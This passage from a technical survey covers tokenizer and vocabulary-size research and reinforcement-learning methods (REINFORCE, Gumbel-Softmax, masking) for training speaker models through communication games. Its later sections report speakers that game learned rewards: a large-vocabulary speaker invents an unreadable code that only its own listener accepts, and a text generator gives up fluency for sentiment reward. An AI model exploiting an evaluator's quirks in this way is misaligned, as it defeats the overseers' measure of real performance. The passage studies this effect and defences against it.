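They also found that bits per byte is a poor predictor of trained models' performance on tasks. They used 85 models that Meister had trained with different tokenizers on the same documents. A useful measure would have a strong negative correlation with task scores, but the correlation was −0.30 on a set of school mathematics problems, −0.28 and −0.22 on two programming tests, and +0.02 on a grammar test.

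The reason is easiest to see in multiple-choice questions. Encoding the correct answer takes some bits to write any of the listed options and some to choose the right one among them. For an untrained model on the exam benchmark MMLU, at the vocabulary size with the lowest score, the correct answer took about 135 bits on average, 95.5 to write one of the options and 40 to choose the right one. Accuracy depends only on the choice. When Schaeffer and Koyejo compared 49 trained models, most of the difference in bits per byte between tokenizers again came from the bits needed to write an option.

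No other measure can remove the problem completely. Schaeffer and Koyejo list three properties that a neutral measure should have:

1. Only the true distribution of text gets the best score.
2. A model's score depends only on how probable it makes each text, and not on where its tokenizer cuts.
3. Untrained models tie.

They prove that no measure can have all three properties if the untrained models give texts different probabilities. Suppose the text comes from the distribution of untrained model A. Some model with A's tokenizer could copy the predictions of untrained model B. A beats this copy by property 1, and the copy scores the same as B by property 2. So A beats B, but property 3 requires the two untrained models to tie. Bits per byte has the first two properties but not the third.

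The recommended vocabulary size depends on how models are scored. Tao and colleagues (2024) argued that most models have vocabularies that are too small, and suggested 216,000 tokens instead of 32,000 for the largest Llama 2 model. They scored each model relative to a baseline that uses only token frequencies. Schaeffer and Koyejo reanalysed their data and found that, for the model sizes tested, vocabularies between about 10,000 and 48,000 did best on this score. When the same models were scored by bits per character, the largest vocabulary tested, about 96,000, always did best.

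### Models that differ only in the tokenizer

The cleanest way to measure a tokenizer's effect is to train models that differ only in their tokenizer. Altıntaş and colleagues did this with 14 tokenizers from existing systems. Each model had about a billion parameters, excluding its embedding tables, and trained on the same mixture of English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi text. Tokens that occurred in several vocabularies started with the same embedding in each model.

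They then asked the models easy questions, such as what the capital of France is, and repeated them with altered text. The changes included typos, missing accents, and Turkish typed on an English keyboard, which turns "ş" into "s". They measured the relative drop in accuracy, so a model that falls from 80% to 60% has a drop of 0.25. The table shows eight of the 14.

| Tokenizer | Method | Vocabulary size | Average drop |
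|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | its own | 32,000 | 0.17 |
| ByT5 | single bytes | 259 | 0.22 |
| XGLM | Unigram | about 256,000 | 0.22 |
| BLOOM | BPE | about 250,000 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | BPE | about 200,000 | 0.24 |
| GPT-2 | BPE | 50,257 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.2 | BPE | about 128,000 | 0.26 |
| Tekken (Mistral) | BPE | about 131,000 | 0.27 |

The BPE tokenizers differ from one another about as much as they differ from ByT5 and XGLM, so the tokenization method explains little of the ranking. XGLM's average benefits greatly from one kind of alteration, which replaces ordinary letters with decorative ones such as letters in circles. This cut accuracy by 53% on average but by only 11% for XGLM, whose tokenizer first converts such characters to plain letters. As a result, the model can never write them. TokenMonster, whose vocabulary was built from English alone, ranked first. Altıntaş and colleagues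 think this is because it splits a word the same way regardless of capitals and spacing. However, its model was less accurate on the unaltered questions. Larger models did only a little better. With Llama 3.2's tokenizer, the drop was 0.26 at 300 million and at one billion parameters, and 0.22 at seven billion.

In TokEval, Meister looked for measurements of a tokenizer that predict model quality, because measuring a tokenizer takes seconds and training a model takes days. Meister trained models of 1.27 billion parameters with 46 tokenizers, varying the method, the chunking rule and the text used to build the vocabulary. Rényi efficiency, which is higher when a tokenizer uses its vocabulary more evenly, had a correlation of −0.80 with bits per byte on 31 languages, so models whose tokenizers used their vocabulary more evenly tended to predict text better. The only measurement that predicted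 the score on a programming test was how often token boundaries matched the boundaries between elements of a program.

These predictions are too coarse to identify the best tokenizer. Meister's formula ranked Llama 3's tokenizer first of 40 on held-out text, but the model trained with it came 21st. Chance is part of the problem, because retraining the same model from different random starting values changes its score. Among the models with the 20 lowest scores, 19 of the 22 gaps between neighbours in the ranking were smaller than the typical change from retraining.

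Lopardo, Salim and colleagues (2026) tested the idea more broadly in *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance*, using 159 models, nine languages, 48 benchmarks and 29 measurements. The best measurement, the number of tokens that begin with a space, had a correlation of only 0.27 with performance. Almost every measurement had a clear positive correlation with some task and a clear negative one with another. Combining two measurements helped very little.

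The choice of tokenizer affected these results. The 14 TokSuite models differed by 4.5 percentage points in average accuracy, and by up to 46 points on a single benchmark. Vocabulary size does not explain the differences. The BLOOM, XGLM and Gemma 2 tokenizers all have about 256,000 tokens, but the models that used them were spread across the ranking. Larger vocabularies did go with better scores in a separate set of English models with 350 million parameters. However, the largest vocabulary also increased the token table from 17 million to 201 million parameters, so the models with larger vocabularies were also bigger.

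### Models that read bytes

A model that reads bytes needs no merges and has only 256 ordinary outputs to choose from, but it must process longer sequences than a model that reads tokens. Most recent designs therefore group neighbouring bytes into patches, so that the large part of the model runs once per patch and a small part predicts the individual bytes. The Byte Latent Transformer of Pagnoni and colleagues (2024) varies the length of its patches, using a small model that estimates how predictable the next byte is. In tests with up to eight billion parameters, it performed as well as models with tokenizers that used the same amount of compute.

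*Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* (Maliyawala and Lisal, November 2026) compares two models of about 350 million parameters, trained on the same 10 billion bytes in the same order. One took fixed four-byte patches as input, and the other took BPE tokens from a vocabulary of 8,000. Both had the same 26 main layers, and their training compute per byte differed by about 2%. The BPE model needed fewer bits per byte on every type of text tested.

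| Test | Byte model | BPE model |
|---|---|---|
| Bits per byte, all text (lower is better) | 0.963 | 0.916 |
| Bits per byte, code (lower is better) | 0.656 | 0.600 |
| Recall of facts | 7.0% | 16.5% |
| Everyday physical reasoning (PIQA) | 58.9% | 61.4% |
| Spelling and letter tasks, after extra training | 53.7% | 40.0% |

Bits per byte favors the BPE model, as Schaeffer and Koyejo showed, but that advantage cannot explain the model's lead on recall of facts. The byte model's better results on letter tasks make sense because it receives every letter as input, while the BPE model has to learn how each token is spelled. The gap in bits per byte shrank during training, from 0.113 after two billion bytes to 0.048 at the end.

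The result on code shows how easily such a comparison can go wrong. The BPE model was trained on sequences of 512 tokens, or about 900 bytes of code. When Maliyawala and Lisal scored it on stretches of 2,048 bytes, its result worsened from 0.600 to 0.843, and the byte model appeared to be better. They trained each model only once, with a vocabulary far smaller than those in commercial use. The two models' token tables also started from differently scaled random values, which may explain part of the gap.

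Gigant and colleagues investigated why tokens help by imitating the effects of BPE tokens, one at a time, in a byte-level model with 1.7 billion parameters. In most cases they removed the imitation halfway through the 100,000 training steps to see whether any benefit remained.

| Effect of BPE tokens | How they imitated it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| More text per training step | Added up the inputs of every four bytes | Large gain, which lasted |
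| Knowing where a token ends | Marked the last byte of each token | Large gain, lost without the marks |
| Knowing where a token starts | Marked the first byte of each token | Gain, which partly remained without the marks |
| Counting positions in tokens | Gave all bytes of a token the same position | Gain, mostly lost afterwards |
| More parameters in the input table | Added a table for short byte sequences | Small gain |
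| Averaging the loss per token | Changed the loss | Almost no change |
| Predicting a whole token at once | Gave the model a token vocabulary as output | Worse than predicting bytes |

A model can infer something about the next letters from where a token ends, because the tokenizer's choice of token depends on those letters. If "lowest" were a single token, a model that received the token "low" could rule out "est" as the next letters, since the tokenizer would otherwise have used the longer token. A byte model that received the letters "low" could not rule out "est" this way.

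The lasting gains came from processing more text and from information about where meaningful pieces begin. A large output vocabulary did not help this model. Gigant and colleagues caution that these results could differ for other model sizes and for languages whose words have a different structure. They tested each effect alone, so they could not see how the effects combine in a real tokenizer.

### How far default means best

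The evidence comparing BPE with Unigram, its closest rival, is mixed. Bostrom and Durrett found in 2020 that Unigram matched or beat BPE in pretraining on English and Japanese, according to *A Corpus-Driven SentencePiece Unigram Tokenizer for Sindhi* (2026). In the TokEval experiments, the five Unigram models were among the best at distinguishing grammatical English sentences from ungrammatical ones, with scores of 82% to 84%. Across 215 languages, they had worse bits per byte than every BPE model in the main comparison, but 184 of those languages were absent from the training data.

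The October 2026 study by Meister and colleagues is larger, with 123 models, 54 tokenizers and 31 languages. Changing only the algorithm, from BPE to Unigram, raised average bits per byte by 0.032 (lower is better), and the tokenizer with the best average used BPE. However, every model in the main comparison trained on the same number of tokens, so models whose tokenizers need more tokens for the same text trained on less text. Matching the amount of text instead reversed the result of one of the study's 25 comparisons that changed only one thing.

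Other decisions mattered as much as the method. Building a BPE vocabulary from English text alone raised the average by 0.039, more than switching to Unigram did. The best tokenizer also varied by language, with 16 of the 54 coming first for at least one of the 31 languages.

BPE is therefore a sound choice for pretraining, and no other method has consistently beaten it. It is weaker on tasks that depend on individual letters, and developers have chosen its vocabulary sizes more from habit and cost than from evidence that those sizes work best. The controlled comparisons test models on predicting existing text, answering multiple-choice questions and doing short tasks. None of them tests models that were trained further with a reward for what they write.

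## What a large vocabulary does to training by communication

Wang and colleagues limit their speaker to messages of ten tokens. With a vocabulary of 15 tokens, there are 15^10 possible ten-token messages, or about 6 × 10^11. With GPT-2's vocabulary, which they give as about 51,000 tokens, there are 51,000^10, or about 10^47.

### More messages than the game needs

A channel's capacity, the most bits one message can carry, is the message length times log₂ V, where V is the vocabulary size. Ten tokens carry up to 39 bits with the small vocabulary and 156 bits with the large one. Picking one of three images takes only log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. With either vocabulary, a speaker has far more messages than the game requires, so very many codes would solve it.

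Few of the possible codes are English. If a code needs one token for each of six colours, a speaker with 15 tokens can assign them in 15 × 14 × 13 × 12 × 11 × 10 ways, or about 3.6 million. A speaker with 51,000 tokens can assign them in about 1.8 × 10^28 ways. Ignoring synonyms, only one assignment gives each colour its English name. A frozen listener that learned from captions responds correctly to that assignment, but each extra token makes it more likely that some other assignment works just as well.

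Speakers send little more than the listener needs, even when they have spare capacity. In *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages*, Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues (2020) trained a speaker and a listener together on a number-guessing game. The speaker saw all eight binary digits of a number, and the listener saw only the last few. The speaker then sent one of 1,024 symbols, which was enough to convey the whole number. In successful runs, the messages carried little more than the digits the listener lacked.

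Vocabulary size still has some effect on what speakers send. Boldt and Mortensen (2022), in *Mathematically Modeling the Lexicon Entropy of Emergent Language*, varied the number of available words in four tasks, and in each, messages became more varied as the vocabulary grew. The rank correlation between vocabulary size and message variety was 0.93 when the listener had to reproduce a number as exactly as possible, where extra words help, but only 0.15 when the listener had to pick out an object among others.

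### Why sampling blocks the gradient

Neural networks learn from gradients, which measure how a small change in each parameter would change the loss. The training program uses them to move every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It can calculate gradients within the listener, and within the speaker up to the token scores, but not through the random draw that picks tokens using those scores.

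In the earlier example, "square" had a score of 2 as the next token after "the red". Raising that score to 2.01 raises the token's probability from 0.114 to 0.115. With the same random number, the program almost always draws the same token as before, so the listener's loss does not change. Occasionally the program draws a different token and the loss jumps. Neither case gives the program a usable slope.

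The average loss over all possible messages changes smoothly with the scores, but computing it exactly would require running the listener on every message. Training programs therefore estimate its gradient from a few sampled messages, usually with one of two methods.

### REINFORCE

REINFORCE treats the listener's response as a reward R(u) for the utterance u, for example log L(t|u). The aim is to raise the average reward J, which is the sum over all utterances of S(u) · R(u), where S(u) is the speaker's probability of producing u. Write ∇ for the derivatives with respect to the speaker's parameters. Since ∇log S(u) = ∇S(u) / S(u),

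∇J = sum over u of R(u) · ∇S(u) = sum over u of S(u) · R(u) · ∇log S(u)

The right-hand side is an average over the speaker's own utterances, so the program can estimate it by drawing a few utterances, multiplying each reward by the gradient of that utterance's log-probability, and averaging the results. This requires only the value of the reward, so the listener can be any system that returns a number, including a person.

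Subtracting a constant b, the baseline, from every reward leaves the average unchanged. The extra term is b times the sum of ∇S(u), and that sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to one. The baseline matters because it turns "was this good?" into "was this better than usual?". If the speaker draws token a at some step, REINFORCE changes the score of each token k in proportion to

(R − b) · (1 − p(k)) if k = a, and −(R − b) · p(k) otherwise

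Suppose the speaker in that example draws "square", the listener fails, and the reward is 0 with a baseline of 0.8. Before multiplying by the learning rate, the score of "square" falls by 0.71, and the scores of "circle", "shape" and "banana" rise by 0.67, 0.03 and 0.002. Without the baseline, a reward of 0 would leave the scores unchanged. Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, measured the effect of a baseline when they adapted a translation model to a new kind of text. The model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, was 20.4 before training with a reward, 22.6 after training without a baseline and 24.5 after training with the average reward as baseline.

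A larger vocabulary slows REINFORCE because the speaker learns about a token directly only when it samples that token. In cross-entropy training, the example supplies the correct token at every position. An untrained speaker that chooses evenly among 15 tokens starts an utterance with "red circle" once in 225 attempts. With 51,000 tokens, it does so once in 2.6 billion. Wang and colleagues trained on 15,000 games for 100 passes, or 1.5 million utterances at one per game.

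In *Reinforcement Learning with Large Action Spaces for Neural Machine Translation*, Yehudai, Choshen and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of vocabulary size. They used cross-entropy to train models that translate into English, some with BPE vocabularies of 1,000 tokens and others with vocabularies of 17,000 to 31,000. They then trained each model further with BLEU as the reward, using a method that is closely related to REINFORCE and compares eight candidate translations per sentence.

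| Source language | 1,000 tokens: BLEU before → after | Gain | 17,000–31,000 tokens: BLEU before → after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 21.83 → 23.23 | 1.40 | 25.07 → 25.67 | 0.60 |
| Czech | 13.79 → 14.62 | 0.83 | 15.16 → 15.33 | 0.17 |
| Russian | 14.63 → 15.73 | 1.10 | 16.67 → 16.90 | 0.23 |
| Turkish | 10.37 → 11.96 | 1.59 | 12.76 → 12.98 | 0.22 |

The reward helped the small-vocabulary models two to seven times as much as the large-vocabulary models. The small-vocabulary models started from lower scores, so they had more room to improve, and their translations remained worse even after training with the reward.

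Yehudai and colleagues got some of the same benefit without changing the vocabulary. They initialised the speaker's output table from BERT, so that tokens with similar uses started with similar rows, and then froze it. What the model learned from one token carried over to its near-synonyms, which raised the gains from the reward by about 1.5 BLEU points on average.

### Straight-through Gumbel-Softmax

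The other method uses the listener's internal calculations as well as its final answer. It starts by adding random noise g_k to each score z_k and taking the token with the highest total. This "Gumbel noise" is g_k = −log(−log r), where r is a random number between 0 and 1. Each token wins with exactly its softmax probability, but all the randomness is now in the noise, which is added to the scores.

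Picking the highest total is still a jump, so the method also computes a smooth version of the choice:

y_k = exp[(z_k + g_k) / τ] / [sum over all tokens j of exp[(z_j + g_j) / τ]]

The temperature τ controls how closely y resembles a single choice. When τ is near zero, almost all the weight falls on the winning token. The straight-through version sends the listener only the winning token in the forward pass, but computes gradients in the backward pass as if it had sent the mixture y. This mismatch biases the gradient. According to *Beyond ReinMax* (2026), a smaller τ reduces the bias but makes the gradient vary more from one draw to the next.

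The backward pass gives every token in the vocabulary a gradient, including tokens that the speaker did not send. Let E_k be the listener's embedding of token k, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the listener. Let h be the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding that the listener received. The apparent benefit of sending token k is then a_k = −(E_k · h), the dot product of the two lists with its sign reversed. Working back through the softmax, training raises the score of token k in proportion to

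(y_k / τ) · (a_k − the average of all a_j, weighted by y_j)

The benefit a_k is a prediction from the slope of the listener's loss at the token the speaker sent. It would be exact if the loss were linear in the embedding, but replacing one token with another is a large step, so the prediction can be badly wrong.

In small games, the extra information usually outweighs the bias. In Kharitonov and colleagues' number-guessing game, more than half of the Gumbel-Softmax runs succeeded, compared with about 20% of the REINFORCE runs. The Gumbel-Softmax runs passed the smooth mixture to the listener during training and used single symbols only for testing. White and colleagues' speakers also did far worse with a bare reward. Long outputs are hard for both methods. *Soft-Di[M]O* (2025), a paper on image generators that produce hundreds or thousands of tokens, describes REINFORCE as unbiased but prohibitively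 variable, and straight-through Gumbel-Softmax as biased and noisy.

A larger vocabulary does not slow Gumbel-Softmax the way it slows REINFORCE, but it can still cause problems. Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov (2022), in *Emergent Quantized Communication*, report that large alphabets are inefficient with Gumbel-Softmax and perform poorly. They searched extensively over alphabet sizes for four games, and their best settings had only 10 to 100 symbols. Their speakers also used few of the available messages. In a game with 1,024 test images, a speaker that could send several symbols produced 391 different messages. These speakers learned from scratch together with their listeners, which may explain why they did worse than Wang and colleagues' speaker, which had a trained listener and learned to win with 51,000 tokens.

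### The highest of many random scores

An idealised calculation shows how vocabulary size affects the benefits a_k. Suppose the listener's embeddings are untrained and consist of independent random numbers from a normal distribution. Then for any gradient h, the benefits are also independent normal numbers, all with the same standard deviation. Measure them in units of that standard deviation and call the highest one M. For any positive number λ,

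exp(λ · average of M) ≤ average of exp(λM) ≤ V · exp(λ²/2)

The first step holds because the exponential curve bends upwards. The second replaces the highest term with the sum of all V terms, each of which averages exp(λ²/2). Taking logarithms gives

average of M ≤ (ln V) / λ + λ/2

The right-hand side is smallest when λ = √(2 ln V), where it equals √(2 ln V). This bound is about 2.3 for 15 tokens and 4.7 for 51,000, while the actual averages are about 1.7 and 4.2. So in the large vocabulary, some token that means nothing to the listener looks, on average, more than twice as useful as the best of 15 random ones.

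The meaningless tokens also have an advantage because there are so many of them. If the embeddings of 15 particular tokens, such as the colour and shape words, are random too, any other token has a 1 in 16 chance of beating the best of them, because each of the 16 is equally likely to come first. About 3,200 of the roughly 51,000 other tokens would therefore beat all 15.

Real listeners differ from those in the calculation. Wang and colleagues' listeners learned from captions, so the embeddings of the 15 caption words are not random, and the right word may have a far higher benefit than chance would give it. The other embeddings get no such training, so they presumably stay close to their random starting values. The calculation also covers only one position in one game, and a token has to do well over many similar games to gain much probability. The calculation explains why a large vocabulary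 offers more ways to exploit a listener, but it cannot predict how often a speaker will find them.

Developers now also train large language models by sending gradients back through embeddings. *Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow* (2026) passes the gradient of a reward model back to the embeddings of a whole response. The paper proves that the resulting model can produce outputs to which the original model assigned zero probability.

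### Pretrained speakers

Because of the factor y_k, the Gumbel-Softmax update depends on whether the speaker is pretrained. An untrained speaker gives all tokens similar weight, so the token with the highest benefit tends to gain weight. A pretrained speaker gives almost no weight to tokens that do not fit the context, so the update barely moves them, however high their benefit. REINFORCE has the same protection because it seldom draws such tokens.

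*Learning Natural Language Generation from Scratch with Truncated Reinforcement Learning* (Martin, Quispe and colleagues, 2021) compares the two kinds of speaker. The speaker received an image and an answer and wrote a question. A second model answered the question, and the speaker earned a reward if that answer matched the one it had received. The experiments used two datasets, one with simple computer-generated scenes and a vocabulary of 86 words, and the other with photographs and a vocabulary of 14,810 words. The table shows how often the second model gave the right answer.

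| Speaker | 86 words | 14,810 words |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch, reward only | 17% | 1% |
| Pretrained on people's or template questions, no reward | 30% | 38% |
| Pretrained, then trained with the reward | 44% | 41% |
| From scratch, words limited by a general language model | 48% | 34% |

When asked for a question about a black cat, the speaker trained from scratch on the larger vocabulary wrote "Amazing" six times. The two datasets also differ in the number of possible answers, 3,149 for the photographs and only 28 for the simple scenes, so the fall from 17% to 1% partly reflects a harder task. But the pretrained speakers did about as well on both datasets, so the harder task alone cannot explain the fall.

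Pretraining narrows the choice at each step to a small part of the vocabulary. *VERPO* (2026), a method for training with a reward, approximates its updates to the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 by using the 128 most probable tokens from each of three related distributions. The three lists could contain up to 384 different tokens, but they overlapped so much that together they averaged only 148 to 171, out of a vocabulary of about 128,000.

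Even 160 tokens per step allow about 10^22 ten-token messages, or 73 bits, far more than a reference game needs. A pretrained speaker therefore still has enough messages to form a code. Its advantage is that most of its likely messages are readable English when training begins.

The same narrowing makes it hard to learn anything to which the pretrained model assigns a low probability. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) simulated REINFORCE on the scores of a pretrained translation model with 30,715 BPE tokens. They gave a reward of 2 for the correct token, 1 for each of the ten tokens initially ranked highest, and 0 for the rest. Within 100,000 updates, the correct token became the most probable only if it had started in second place. If it started below fourth place, its probability hardly rose even after a million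 updates. In real contexts where the model did not rank the correct token first, that token was in fourth place or lower about half the time.

The REINFORCE update above shows why, since "circle" gets most of the probability that "square" loses. A token that already has a high probability is drawn often, and its probability rises whenever its reward is above the baseline, while a better token with a low probability is rarely drawn. With a learned listener, this inertia keeps both unreadable codes and unusual but useful English wording from developing.

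### Limiting the choice at each step

A mask lets a speaker keep its full vocabulary while choosing from only part of it. Before the softmax, the program sets the scores of the excluded tokens to minus infinity, or in practice to a large negative number. Those tokens get zero probability, and the remaining probabilities rise to add up to one. Hashimoto and Tsuruoka (2018) used the idea early on in *Accelerated Reinforcement Learning for Sentence Generation by Vocabulary Prediction*, choosing a small vocabulary for each input before training. They pointed out that a sentence of 100 words uses at most 100 different ones. They wanted to speed up REINFORCE, which ran several times slower than cross-entropy training.

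Among the speakers that Martin and colleagues trained for the larger vocabulary without example questions from the task, the most successful used a mask from GPT-2, which let it choose only words to which GPT-2 gave more than a small probability at each step. GPT-2 received 100 example questions as a prompt but no training on the task. The speaker depended on the mask, however. When Martin and colleagues trained a similar speaker, masked by a model trained on the task's questions, to work without its mask at test time, its success rate on photographs fell from 35% to 7%. It gave only 8% of its probability to the words that the mask would have allowed.

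*Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues, 2022) introduced Natural Language Policy Optimization (NLPO). Ramamurthy and colleagues suspected that vocabularies of 32,000 to 50,000 tokens were a core cause of unstable training. NLPO limits which tokens the speaker can choose, using a mask computed from a copy of the speaker that is updated only periodically. At each step, the mask allows the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities under the copy add up to more than p, usually 0.9. The rest of the algorithm is PPO, a relative of REINFORCE that limits the size of each update.

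In one test, GPT-2 had to continue film reviews as positively as possible, and a sentiment classifier supplied the reward. Perplexity, a measure of fluency, is higher when a separate language model gives the text less probability. Most runs also used a KL penalty, which grows as the speaker's probabilities move away from the original model's.

| Training | Positive sentiment | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
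| None | 0.489 | 32.2 |
| PPO, all tokens | 0.602 | 33.8 |
| NLPO, p = 0.9 | 0.611 | 33.8 |
| NLPO, p = 0.5 | 0.588 | 32.4 |
| NLPO, p = 0.1 | 0.579 | 32.5 |
| PPO without KL penalty | 0.838 | 41.9 |
| NLPO without KL penalty | 0.858 | 41.4 |

The mask made little difference here, and without the KL penalty it did not stop the speaker from becoming less fluent to earn more reward. This is unsurprising, since the mask comes from a recent copy of the speaker and changes as the speaker changes. The evidence for NLPO is better on other tasks. When both methods followed supervised training, human raters preferred NLPO's text to PPO's on all five tasks where they compared the two. However, Ramamurthy and colleagues warn that the mask removes the wrong tokens if the starting model has not learned the task's language.

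### Low-probability tokens in recent work

Most developers still leave the full vocabulary available and rely on the reward to steer the model, according to a survey of reinforcement learning for language models, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026). The alternatives it describes include masks that enforce a grammar and models that choose from a small set of learned actions, which a second model turns into tokens. Researchers have tested the learned actions only on models of moderate size. *VAM* (2026) lists the allowed actions in the prompt instead of changing the scores, and ends the attempt with a penalty if the model chooses anything else. This works for chess, where a position has a short list of legal moves, but no prompt could usefully list 50,000 tokens. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) replaces single tokens in the model's reasoning with mixtures of token embeddings weighted by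 Gumbel-Softmax, which makes the training signal smoother but the reasoning unreadable.

*Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) identifies a numerical problem with using the full vocabulary. Developers usually generate text with one program and compute updates with another. The two round numbers differently, so they give slightly different probabilities. If no score differs by more than ε, the log-probability of a token with probability p differs by at most about 2ε(1 − p). This limit is 0.02ε for a token with probability 0.99 and about 2ε for a very rare one. The errors do not cancel, because the generating program is more likely to draw a rare token when it has overestimated that token's probability.

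Li and colleagues therefore mask out any token whose probability is less than e^−13 (about 0.0000023) times that of the most probable token. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems with RLOO, a form of REINFORCE whose baseline is the average reward of the other answers to the same problem. Training collapsed early with plain RLOO but stayed stable with the mask. The model trained with both the mask and another correction for the mismatch scored 26.55% higher on a set of competition problems than the plain RLOO model did at its peak.

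They also prove that the mask changes the average reward by at most the product of the maximum reward, the response length, and the largest probability the mask removes at any step. With rewards of 0 or 1 and responses of up to 16,384 tokens, this bound is useful only if the mask never removes more than about 0.00006 of the probability at any step. The stronger evidence that the mask has little effect is Li and colleagues' report that it removes almost no probability in nearly all contexts.

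In *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) reached a conclusion that seems to point the other way. They found that ordinary training with a reward suppresses useful low-probability tokens such as "wait", "however" and "perhaps", which often begin a new line of reasoning. A common remedy, a bonus for keeping the model's choices varied, made training collapse sooner because it also raised the chance of irrelevant tokens such as "cost" and "fine".

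One method takes a reference distribution, drops tokens with less than 2% of the top token's probability, and redistributes their probability among the rest. It then penalises the model for moving away from that distribution, but only at positions where the model drew a rare, plausible token and the answer did worse than average. The method averaged 60.17% on five mathematics benchmarks, 2.66 percentage points more than the best earlier method.

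The two findings are compatible, because Li and colleagues' cutoff is almost 9,000 times lower than Huang and colleagues'. Suppose the most probable token has probability 0.95 and "wait" has 0.03. Both methods keep "wait", since even Huang and colleagues' higher cutoff is only 2% of 0.95, or 0.019. NLPO with p = 0.9 would remove it, because the top token alone exceeds 0.9. A strict mask can thus remove the words a speaker needs to try something new.

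In both of these studies, a program checks the final answer, so a stray token earns nothing by itself, but a learned listener can reward one. In training by communication, a mask can therefore also stop the speaker from sending tokens that the listener has never learned. This requires a mask from a fixed language model, as in Martin and colleagues' experiment, because a mask that changes with the speaker will eventually allow whatever the listener rewards.

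## A speaker with 15 tokens and a speaker with 51,000

In 2020, White and colleagues trained speakers with a 15-word vocabulary to play the ShapeWorld game. In 2021, Wang and colleagues, a group that included all three earlier authors, compared a speaker with 15 tokens to one with GPT-2's full BPE vocabulary of about 51,000. The models in both studies were small recurrent networks, which process text one token at a time and carry a fixed-length list of numbers from each step to the next. They learned only from the game's data, unlike the pretrained models that developers now train with rewards.

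### The 15-word game

In each ShapeWorld game, the speaker needs to give the target's colour, its shape or both. Because the vocabulary has only 15 words, White and colleagues could run the full Rational Speech Act model, which weighs every possible utterance, and treat its score as an upper limit for a trained speaker. They could not do this for the Colors data, where people's descriptions contain about 1,400 different tokens.

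White and colleagues divided their 60,000 ShapeWorld training games into three equal parts so that they could score each speaker with held-out listeners, meaning listeners it had not trained with. The first part trained the speakers and the listener they practised on. The second trained a validation listener, and the researchers kept the version of each speaker that did best with it. The third trained nine evaluation listeners for the final scores. The held-out listeners learn the same language from different examples, so a private code between a speaker and its own listener should not work with them.

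The speaker trained by communication passed this test and also handled unfamiliar targets. White and colleagues removed every red target from one version of the training games, every square from another, and five combinations such as "red circle" from a third, then tested the speakers on the removed targets. The speaker trained by communication came closer to the full Rational Speech Act model than any other speaker. A captioning speaker that saw all three images did poorly.

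The speaker's language still drifted somewhat. On ShapeWorld it sometimes sent one word, such as "blue", although the captions only ever had "blue shape", which is harmless and arguably better English. On Colors, a language model trained on people's descriptions gave the speaker's words a lower probability than those of the captioning speakers. White and colleagues could not tell whether this language was creative but acceptable or hard for a person to follow.

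### The same game with GPT-2's tokens

Wang and colleagues first trained each listener on the true captions of 15,000 random three-image games, and every listener reached at least 92% accuracy on unseen games. They then froze the listeners and trained each speaker with Gumbel-Softmax on a separate set of 15,000 games, in which it sent messages to one frozen listener. The speaker never saw a caption, so everything it learned about words came from the listener.

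The speaker and listener shared a vocabulary of 15 tokens in one condition and GPT-2's vocabulary of about 51,000 in the other. Wang and colleagues wanted a vocabulary typical of large pretrained models because they hoped to use GPT-2 as the speaker later, but in this study they used only its tokenizer. The listener had to learn 512 numbers for each token from the captions, which comes to about 26 million numbers for the larger vocabulary. The captions used so few words that they contained at most a few dozen different tokens, so training gave no meaning to about 99.9% of that vocabulary.

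The table shows how often the listener picked the target, averaged over ten runs. Guessing would give 33%. The last column is the share of the speaker's tokens that also occur in ShapeWorld captions.

| Vocabulary | Own listener, training games | Own listener, new games | Held-out listener, training games | Held-out listener, new games | Caption tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 tokens | 99% | 90% | 80% | 80% | 100% |
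| 51,000 tokens | 98% | 94% | 37% | 36% | 1% |

With its own listener, the large-vocabulary speaker did slightly better on new games than the small-vocabulary one. It succeeded on images it had never seen, so it cannot have memorised the training games. It had learned a systematic code that only its own listener could read. The 36% is probably no better than guessing, because its standard error, printed as 0.06, appears to be a fraction, which would make it six percentage points.

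The small-vocabulary speaker also did worse with a held-out listener, falling from 90% with its own listener to 80%. A speaker can evidently exploit one listener's quirks using only colour and shape words, but it has few options, and most of what works with its own listener also works with others. The 100% in the last column was guaranteed, because this speaker had no other tokens to send.

The messages are easy to recognise as a code. For a target with the caption "red shape", the large-vocabulary speaker sent "suppressed suppressed Mix suppressed Pagan Mix Mix Pagan Mix". For a grey target, it sent strings such as "Macedichickarios", which joins several tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary.

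### Confidence in strings no caption contained

Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to poor calibration. In their account, a listener gives high-confidence answers to strings it never met in training, and the speaker learns to send those strings. They measured the listener's uncertainty by its entropy. If the listener gives the three images probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + p₃ log p₃)

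A listener that assigns probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 to three images has an entropy of 0.11, using natural logarithms. If it assigns each image a probability of one third, its entropy is 1.10, the maximum for three images. Wang and colleagues describe an ideal listener as one with zero entropy on true captions and maximum entropy on strings unrelated to the game.

Listeners were tested on three sets of utterances. The high-overlap set consisted of true captions, so all of its tokens were caption tokens. The medium-overlap set came from a speaker trained against 30 listeners, and 51.6% of its tokens were caption tokens. The low-overlap set came from the speaker trained against a single listener and contained no caption tokens. An ideal listener would have had its highest entropy on the low-overlap set, but a single listener had very low entropy there. An average over 30 separately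 trained listeners was much closer to the ideal.

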